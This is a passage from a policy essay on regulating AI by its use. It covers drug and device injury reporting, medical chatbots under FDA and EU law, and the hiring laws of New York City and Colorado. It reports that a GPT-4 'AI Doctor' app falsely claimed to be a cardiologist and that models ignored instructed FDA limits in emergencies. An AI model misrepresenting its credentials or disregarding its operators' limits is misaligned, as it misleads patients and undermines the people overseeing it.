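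The FDA had a sensible reason for starting the programme. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of device reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Speaking as head of the FDA's device centre, Shuren said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the exemptions covered well-known risks and left staff free to look for new ones. But a surgeon choosing between two staplers needs to know how often each fails, even if the type of failure is familiar. Anyone outside the FDA who calculated a reporting ratio for staplers would also have used far too small a value for *a*.

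The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports, 5.7 million according to KFF Health News and more than 6 million according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. Manufacturers may still summarise some malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. One company's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. An outsider unaware of the rule change might have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

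### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, is the best-known case of a common injury that spontaneous reports failed to reveal. The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Many were older people with arthritis. Heart attacks are common at that age, so doctors would have had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one.

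The first strong evidence that Vioxx might cause heart attacks came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. In the results, published in 2000 and covering about 8,000 patients, heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, rather than because Vioxx damaged it. This couldn't be tested with the trial's data because no group took a placebo.

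A second trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Merck gave about 2,600 patients either Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Those on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years (100 people taking the drug for one year, for example), compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial early and took Vioxx off the market worldwide.

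The difference between 1.50 and 0.78 is one extra event for about every 139 years of treatment. A doctor with 30 patients on Vioxx would see one extra event about every four and a half years, among the heart attacks and strokes that such patients have anyway. Even a very observant doctor could not have noticed this, but the extra events added up to a disaster across 20 million patients.

Insurance records could have revealed Vioxx's heart risk sooner. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million patients of the insurer Kaiser and published the results in The Lancet in 2005. Patients on Vioxx were about 1.6 times as likely to develop serious heart disease as those on Celebrex, a similar drug. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. The records were from 1999 to 2001, so Kaiser had much of the evidence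 years before Merck withdrew the drug.

### Rare and distinctive injuries

Reports are much better at finding injuries that rarely happen without the product. Trials before sale usually have too few patients to detect these. If none of the n people in a trial suffers a particular injury, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot exclude a risk of one in 2,000, which would mean 500 injuries among a million users.

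Reports quickly revealed an injury caused by RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. American doctors began giving it to babies in late 1998. By July 1999 the national database of vaccine reactions held 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. Health officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The condition is rare, usually sends a baby to hospital and often came within two weeks of the vaccine, so doctors connected it to the vaccine. Strange-looking heart valves were a similar clue to the harm from fen-phen.

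The Canadian skin reactions complicate this account, because doctors reported only 4% of them even though few injuries are more distinctive. But a small share of cases can be enough for a regulator. Four per cent of 674 is about 27 reports, and if several of these named the same new drug, they would stand out because there would otherwise be almost none. With heart attacks, even a reporting rate of 50% might not have been enough, since the reports would have looked like the heart attacks older people have anyway.

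### Searching health records directly

After Vioxx, Congress wanted the FDA to look for harm without waiting for reports. A 2007 law required the agency to build what became Sentinel, a system for searching insurance and medical records. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same computer program, and they run it and return the totals. The records include people who took a drug and weren't harmed as well as people who were, so the FDA can calculate the rate of harm.

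The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010 and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, an older blood thinner, also causes bleeding, but doctors were so used to this that they may seldom have reported it. When the FDA checked the records through Sentinel's pilot version, bleeding in the brain or gut was about twice as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. The reports alone could have led doctors to avoid the new drug without good reason.

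That first comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients did, and it found that dabigatran caused far less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. Knowing the number of users is a big improvement, but it is not enough unless the two groups are similar.

Sentinel also depends on someone recording the harm as a diagnosis. Unapproved uses are hard to study separately when claims omit the reason for a prescription. A hospital's records may not identify which device a surgeon used, and Shuren said the FDA could not actively monitor devices until manufacturers put a unique code on each one.

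### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point in their approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

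The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

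The protection gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes. A hospital that reports that a patient's cancer has spread gains nothing and may fear a lawsuit. Pilots are also well placed to notice a problem, because a pilot who flies too low usually finds out within minutes and survives to describe it. A gynaecologist may not learn for months that a patient's cancer has spread if another doctor is treating the patient by then.

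This success does not mean that reports can replace testing. The FAA certifies aircraft designs before airlines may use them and licenses pilots, and accidents are investigated whether or not anyone files a report. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot measure how often something happens. Confidential reporting helps make a well-tested system safer, but there is little reason to think it could have made untested aircraft safe enough for passengers.

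### When reports can replace testing before sale

Reports are an acceptable substitute for testing only if society can tolerate the injuries that happen before anyone spots the pattern. Evans and his co-authors required at least three reports for a signal. If people report 6% of cases, as the median in Hazell and Shakir implies, then about 3/0.06 = 50 people will have been injured by the time the third report arrives. Fifty mild rashes may be acceptable if a useful product reaches patients a year sooner, but fifty deaths from a new sleeping pill would be hard to justify. When a single event could kill thousands, as with a biological weapon, waiting for even the first report makes no sense.

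Someone must also recognise the harm and connect it with the product. If the hospital's dosing assistant suggests ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, the pharmacist can see the mistake on the screen. But if it suggests doses slightly too high for older patients, a few more of them will have strokes or bleeds, no single doctor will see anything unusual, and the software will appear to be working normally, as the morcellator did. The hospital would need a trial or a comparison of patients' records to find the error.

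People who notice harm need a place to report it and a reason to do so. Hospitals had a legal duty to report harm from morcellators, but the duty was not enough to make them do it. A duty to report AI incidents could fail in the same way unless it comes with inspections, protection from penalties or both. Regulators also need figures on use to tell whether a product draws many reports because it is dangerous or because many people use it. AI developers with logs are better placed than drug companies to provide these figures, since they can count how many people asked about medicines.

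Finally, somebody must be willing and able to stop the harm once the reports arrive. The drug Mediator stayed on sale for years after the first warnings. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, argues that the FDA loses much of its power once a product is on the market, because companies have the most reason to cooperate while they still want approval. A developer can switch off or correct a chatbot within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, which is faster than a drug recall. The developer can't do this with a model it has published for anyone to download, so those models have to be tested before release.

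## General-purpose chatbots used for medical advice

People ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions, such as whether chest pain after a long flight is serious, although no regulator has approved these products for diagnosis. Using a chatbot this way is the closest AI counterpart to off-label prescribing, except that no doctor makes the decision and no label lists the approved uses. Device regulators could in principle intervene, but their power depends largely on what the developer says the chatbot is for.

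### How software becomes a medical device

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces this definition, which covers software as well as physical instruments. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar test and defines the manufacturer's intention by the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. According to its preamble, software for general purposes is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

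The EU's highest court took this approach in 2012, under an earlier law. BioSemi sold equipment for recording the brain's electrical activity, and a competitor, Brain Products, argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, even though a doctor could obviously use it on a patient.

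There are good reasons to give the maker's purpose so much weight. Kitchen scales, torches and search engines all have medical uses, but requiring FDA approval for a torch would make little sense. A reviewer also needs a purpose to test a product against, such as finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray.

The developer of a general assistant gains a great deal by disclaiming medical use. If the assistant is not a medical device, the developer does not have to register it, submit evidence before selling it, follow the manufacturing rules for devices or report injuries to the FDA. The FDA may therefore never receive the injury reports that would show whether the assistant should have been regulated as a device.

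A developer that advertises its app as a doctor will find it hard to defend the app by pointing to a disclaimer in the terms of service. But as with trazodone, knowing about a use is not legally the same as intending it. A developer can know that millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms and still say, with some legal support, that it does not intend the chatbot for diagnosis.

### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

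On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software for clinical decision support and for general wellness. It replaced the decision support guidance with another version on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said he wanted to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

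Congress had already excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
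3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to one.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant reads a patient's age, weight and latest clotting test, then gives a pharmacist several possible doses of a blood thinner with the guideline behind each. It could meet all four criteria, and the hospital could use it without FDA review. It would fail the fourth criterion if doctors used it for a patient who was bleeding heavily, because the FDA assumes nobody would have time to check its reasoning. It would fail the third if the hospital offered it to patients at home. The FDA writes that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

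The fourth criterion is hard for language models to meet even when a professional is using them. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the data behind the software and the studies that validated it, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. A hospital or software company could do this for a tool that calculates doses of one blood thinner, but the developer of a general-purpose model could hardly do it for every medical question.

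MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. The FDA's sentence about patients, on its own, seems to cover any chatbot that tells someone at home which tablets to take, but the definition still depends on intended use.

The wellness guidance gives suppliers another way to avoid regulation. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy life, including ones that may help people live well with a chronic illness. An app may claim that tracking sleep and exercise can help someone live well with anxiety, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The category also excludes any product intended to guide treatment decisions such as doses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. An ordinary app has a fixed set of screens,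 so its supplier can keep it within these limits, but a chatbot conversation that starts with advice about going to bed earlier can move on to how much trazodone to take.

| Product | Who it is for | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that lists dosing options and its reasons | Hospital pharmacist with time to check | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| The same assistant in an emergency | Doctor who must act at once | Device |
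| App sold to tell people what dose to take | Patient | Device |
| App that encourages better sleep | Anyone | Not a device, if unrelated to disease |
| General assistant that answers a dosing question | Anyone | Not treated as a device at present |

A patient might receive identical advice from the products in the third and fifth rows.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has since considered generative AI more directly, but it has not made a decision or changed its policy. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for views. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's method of judging risk, which uses two axes. The first runs from software that only informs people, to software that directs them to do something, to software that acts autonomously. The second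 is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer.

Two concerns in the FDA's discussion paper apply closely to chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether software for patients is riskier because they may be less able to judge an answer, and recognises that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. But the paper does not settle which generative functions are devices, a question that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers.

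For medical devices, the FDA would regulate the use rather than the model. The company selling the finished device would have to evaluate it, even if another company had trained the underlying model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, which device makers could then cite in their applications. This would help a small company that cannot inspect the model it depends on, but only if the developer chose to take part.

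The FDA also proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge, reasoning and safety. Its maker would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside normal care without letting it affect any patient. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The record of adverse-event reporting is a reason for caution, because closer monitoring will not help much if it only means waiting for doctors and patients to send in reports.

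RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for how well these devices work, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. The medical groups and the Chamber both have something to gain, since doctors would rather not be sued for a developer's mistakes and the Chamber's members include model developers.

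By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. It had admitted some generative products to a pilot scheme called TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### How suppliers describe their products

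In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness app data. The company said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI suggested using ChatGPT Health to understand test results and prepare for appointments, but said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company did not initially offer it in the EU, Switzerland or the UK.

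A few days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and other health organisations. The company also let American subscribers connect their health records to Claude. Anthropic said Claude would include disclaimers suited to the context, acknowledge uncertainty and refer people to health professionals for personal guidance.

Explaining someone's test results is hard to separate from diagnosis. A chatbot that tells a user that two of her results together often mean failing kidneys has given her a probable diagnosis, even if the company calls it something else. A company that offers a health product also has a weaker argument that its customers merely happen to use a general tool for medical purposes. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health for people with health questions, and the FDA could treat the product's features and advertising as evidence that OpenAI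 intends it for medical use, but the agency has not publicly done so.

Smaller suppliers have been much less careful. In November 2024, researchers searched the web and the Google, Apple and GPT app stores for health products built on language models. They described 16, 11 of them for the general public, and found that none was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The list was only a selection, and some of the products, such as one for writing clinical notes, might not need approval.

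One of the 16, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, had an estimated 5 million downloads. Its Hong Kong developer used GPT-4 to power an "AI Doctor" that claimed to be a cardiologist or another specialist. When the researchers described breathlessness, chest pain, anxiety and nausea after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, water and light exercise. These symptoms can mean a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill within hours. The app carried a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice. Existing law already covered the app because it openly presented itself as a doctor, but regulators and the app store failed to enforce the rules.

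A supplier that accepts a narrow purpose can get its tool certified as a medical device. In 2025, Prof. Valmed, a German tool that uses a language model to help health professionals search vetted medical sources, obtained this certification in the EU.

### What chatbots do with medical questions

Developers cannot easily make a model's answers match its stated purpose. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would stay within the FDA's criteria for software that is not a medical device. The researchers gave the models the criteria, told them to comply, and then asked about preventive care and medical emergencies. Both models complied on preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that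 would make software a device. When the researchers posed as a desperate junior doctor, both models gave such answers in other cases too.

The advice was medically appropriate, and some of it, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what a trained bystander would do. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and newer models generally follow instructions better. But a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have withheld the naloxone advice. Making chatbots comply with the criteria could therefore make them more dangerous in the most urgent cases.

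Warnings in the answers themselves have almost disappeared. Sonali Sharma, Roxana Daneshjou and their colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a warning that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for images.

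Dropping disclaimers from answers may not have made users much less safe, because people quickly learn to skip a warning that appears every time. But the developer keeps the legal benefit of a disclaimer in its terms of service, which few users read, while the answer on the screen reads like advice from a confident doctor. Anthropic's promise of disclaimers suited to the context suggests that some developers may be moving back towards selective warnings.

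A model's medical knowledge is also a poor guide to how well people do with its help. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults, published in 2026 but using models from 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, often a search engine.

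When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was significantly better than these users at naming a condition and about as good at choosing what to do. Many of the people using the models left out important symptoms. Others received a correct suggestion along with some wrong ones and did not pick it out.

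This is strong evidence for premise 2, that tests of a model alone do not predict what it will do in use. An examiner who tested only whether the models could name the condition would have passed all three. But the participants were acting out an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. Newer models are also much better at medical conversations. On HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades answers in 5,000 conversations against criteria written by doctors, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, released in April 2025, scored 60%. The models on sale in late 2026 are even more capable. A model that asks about the missing symptoms could remove much of the problem, but a test with prepared conversations cannot show whether a frightened person answers the questions or follows the advice.

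Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's sex and race, and collected 960 answers about how urgently the patient needed care. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The test used written cases rather than real conversations. OpenAI has since replaced its models, so a hospital or regulator in December 2026 would have to repeat the test to learn whether the result still holds.

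### Whether predictable use should count as intended use

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that EU device law should have suppliers start with all the uses they could reasonably foresee, and test and monitor the model for those. At present a supplier states the intended use, then identifies the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors the result, which the paper calls walking forward. But a language model adapted for medicine keeps many of its general abilities, so a doctor's question can easily take it beyond the use that the supplier assessed.

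The proposal concerns specialised medical models, but the reasoning applies more strongly to general chatbots, because their medical use is foreseeable and developers measure and publicise it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

One reply is that unintended use is an old problem that device regulators already handle. Doctors use many devices in ways the makers did not plan, and the law leaves much of the responsibility to doctors and hospitals. A model also has so many foreseeable uses that assessing them all in advance could be unworkable, and health systems are often better placed than the supplier to see how people use it. This reply is good for specialised tools inside a hospital but weak for a chatbot at home, where there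 is no doctor or hospital to take over the responsibility.

The more serious objection is that treating predictable use as intended use would deprive people of useful information. A developer that had to prove its assistant safe for every illness might block medical questions. People who can't afford a doctor, or whose child is sick in the middle of the night, would then go back to search engines. Losing access to the 2024 models might not have hurt them, because the control group in the Oxford trial did at least as well without those models, but losing access to newer models could hurt them if those models help people more. The rule would also be hard to confine to chatbots. Search engines and medical encyclopaedias have predictable medical uses too, and the makers of trazodone would be breaking the law by selling a drug they know people mostly take for insomnia.

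The FDA's idea of testing competence weakens part of this objection. Medical schools do not examine students on every disease before letting them treat patients, and a developer could likewise test an assistant on a broad sample of cases, including conversations with real people. The law could also apply only when a developer builds or advertises features for health, such as a connection to medical records. This rule would cover ChatGPT Health without covering every product that can discuss health. But a developer could avoid it by dropping the health features and leaving people to paste their test results into the ordinary chatbot, which would be no safer.

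### When the patient asks the question

Someone in a hospital can be required to write a justification for using a dosing assistant, but nobody has to write one when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot a dosing question at home. The developer has the test results and the logs, but it does not justify that use because it says the product is not for treatment. The patient knows why she is asking and what her alternatives are, but she cannot judge the evidence, and her doctor may not know that she asked.

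American states have started to regulate parts of this use. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health professional's licence or that a licensed professional is giving the advice. This rule would apply to a chatbot that calls itself a cardiologist, but not to one that gives the same advice without claiming to be a doctor. Illinois went further in 2025 by forbidding companies to offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it. Applying that rule requires deciding when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. The distinction matters to many people. In a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for their mental health.

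A developer could supply most of the missing justification without claiming that its chatbot is a doctor. It could choose a few common and dangerous questions, such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance, and run a trial like Oxford's comparing people who use the current model with people who use a search engine or a nurse's phone line. It could publish separate results for the people least able to describe their symptoms, and repeat the trial when it replaced the model. With 230 million people asking health questions each week, even a small difference in either direction would affect many of them.

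## Hiring and lending laws in New York City, Colorado and Texas

Use-based regulation should work for hiring and lending if it works anywhere. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI, or a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, has chosen the purpose, keeps records and can be sued. That makes these uses much easier to regulate than a chatbot that answers medical questions at home. New York City passed a narrow law on hiring. Colorado passed a broad law but replaced it before it took effect, and Texas considered a broad bill but enacted a quite different law.

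### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to tools that screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion. CIO Dive reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would enforce it from 5 July 2023. The law covers a tool that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if this output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The department defines that last condition narrowly in its rules, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

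As N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. In the notice, the employer must explain how to request a different selection process, but it doesn't have to provide one. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

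The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

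American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

A high ratio doesn't show that the tool selects good employees, because a program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The audit estimates who might be treated unfairly, which is only one part of justifying the tool's use. It doesn't compare the tool with having a person read the applications.

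### Why so few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices from 13. One reason, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, is that employers have broad discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions.

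An employer can use this discretion without obviously lying. Suppose a company weights the tool's score at 30%, and experience and a manager's opinion of the application at 35% each. The score is not the heaviest criterion, so the company concludes that it needs no audit. But if the manager has time to open only the 50 highest-scoring of 500 applications, the company has in practice rejected the other 450 on their scores alone. An inspector who knew this might well decide that the law applied, but the company does not have to send its reasoning to anyone.

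The 4.6% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many employers should have posted an audit. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether an employer without a posted audit had no such tool, had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or was breaking the law.

The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all those that Wright and colleagues found showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason to stop using the tool or to reconsider whether the law applied. Gerchick and her co-authors (2025) later searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, a small number for a city with so many large employers.

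In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and about three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

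The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the auditors knew no more than the department about how much weight a manager gave a score. But the department had looked at the same companies and missed problems that the auditors could find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

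The department had mainly relied on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in those two years. A candidate who gets no notice usually doesn't know that the employer used a tool, so the worst offenders, those that give no notice, are the least likely to attract complaints.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went much further. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The EU AI Act has a similar list of high-risk uses.

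Under Colorado's law, as reproduced in a later amending bill from the state's General Assembly, developers' main duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the intended and contracted uses of their systems. They also had to give deployers information about each system's data, limitations and testing.

Deployers had a matching duty of care. They had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment every year. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and benefits, the risk of discrimination, the measures of performance and the plan for monitoring. Deployers also had to tell people when they used such a system. Anyone refused a job or a loan could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from several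 of these duties.

The impact assessment would have covered most of what a justification needs, but the deployer did not have to compare the system with alternatives. The attorney general could request the assessment but did not have to approve it.

Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act before deployers had to comply with it. Lawmakers first moved the starting date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. A bipartisan committee had recommended a narrower law after what Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls mounting concerns about overregulation. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

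The replacement drops the impact assessments. It also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Critics predicted that the 2024 Act would be expensive, and supporters predicted that it would reduce discrimination. The Act never took effect, so there is no evidence for either prediction.

### What Colorado will require from January 2027

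The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit might delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date in late November.

The law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. To do this, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The main duties are these:

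- Developers that sell a tool for such decisions must tell deployers its intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data, and warn them of important updates.
- Deployers must give notice that they use the tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played.
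- The person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

A rejected applicant should learn more from this than from a New York audit. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, give the example of an employer that tells a candidate it weighted an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. But the employer does not have to test the tool for bias or show that it works. The law largely exempts health care providers except when they are hiring, so the hospital with the dosing assistant need only give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

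Small firms are no longer exempt. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with California, whose rules start on the same day but apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only to tools that make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

Lenders already had a similar duty under federal law, which requires them to tell people the main reasons for refusing credit. Colorado will accept the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires. The federal duty applies whenever a lender refuses credit, whether or not the lender used AI. This is an important advantage over New York's law, because lender and applicant both know the refusal happened, and the lender can't escape the duty by deciding its software isn't covered. The stated reasons may still be wrong if the lender doesn't understand its own model.

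#### When a tool influences a decision

The scope of Colorado's law, like that of New York's, depends largely on the definition of influence. The August draft offered two possible tests. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

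The state chose one of them in an interim draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the draft. The state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the tool's output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. An employer could rebut this presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that the manager had independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant.

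Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful manager who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger it. Some of these managers will indeed have ignored the tool. But an outsider can't know what a manager was thinking, while the employer can record what the manager read, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce the evidence. In New York, by contrast, if the employer says nothing, the city must prove that the score affected the decision.

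The presumption will matter only if someone checks. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's office in the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days' work a week. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, urged the state to strengthen the rules.

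### Texas and the job advertisement

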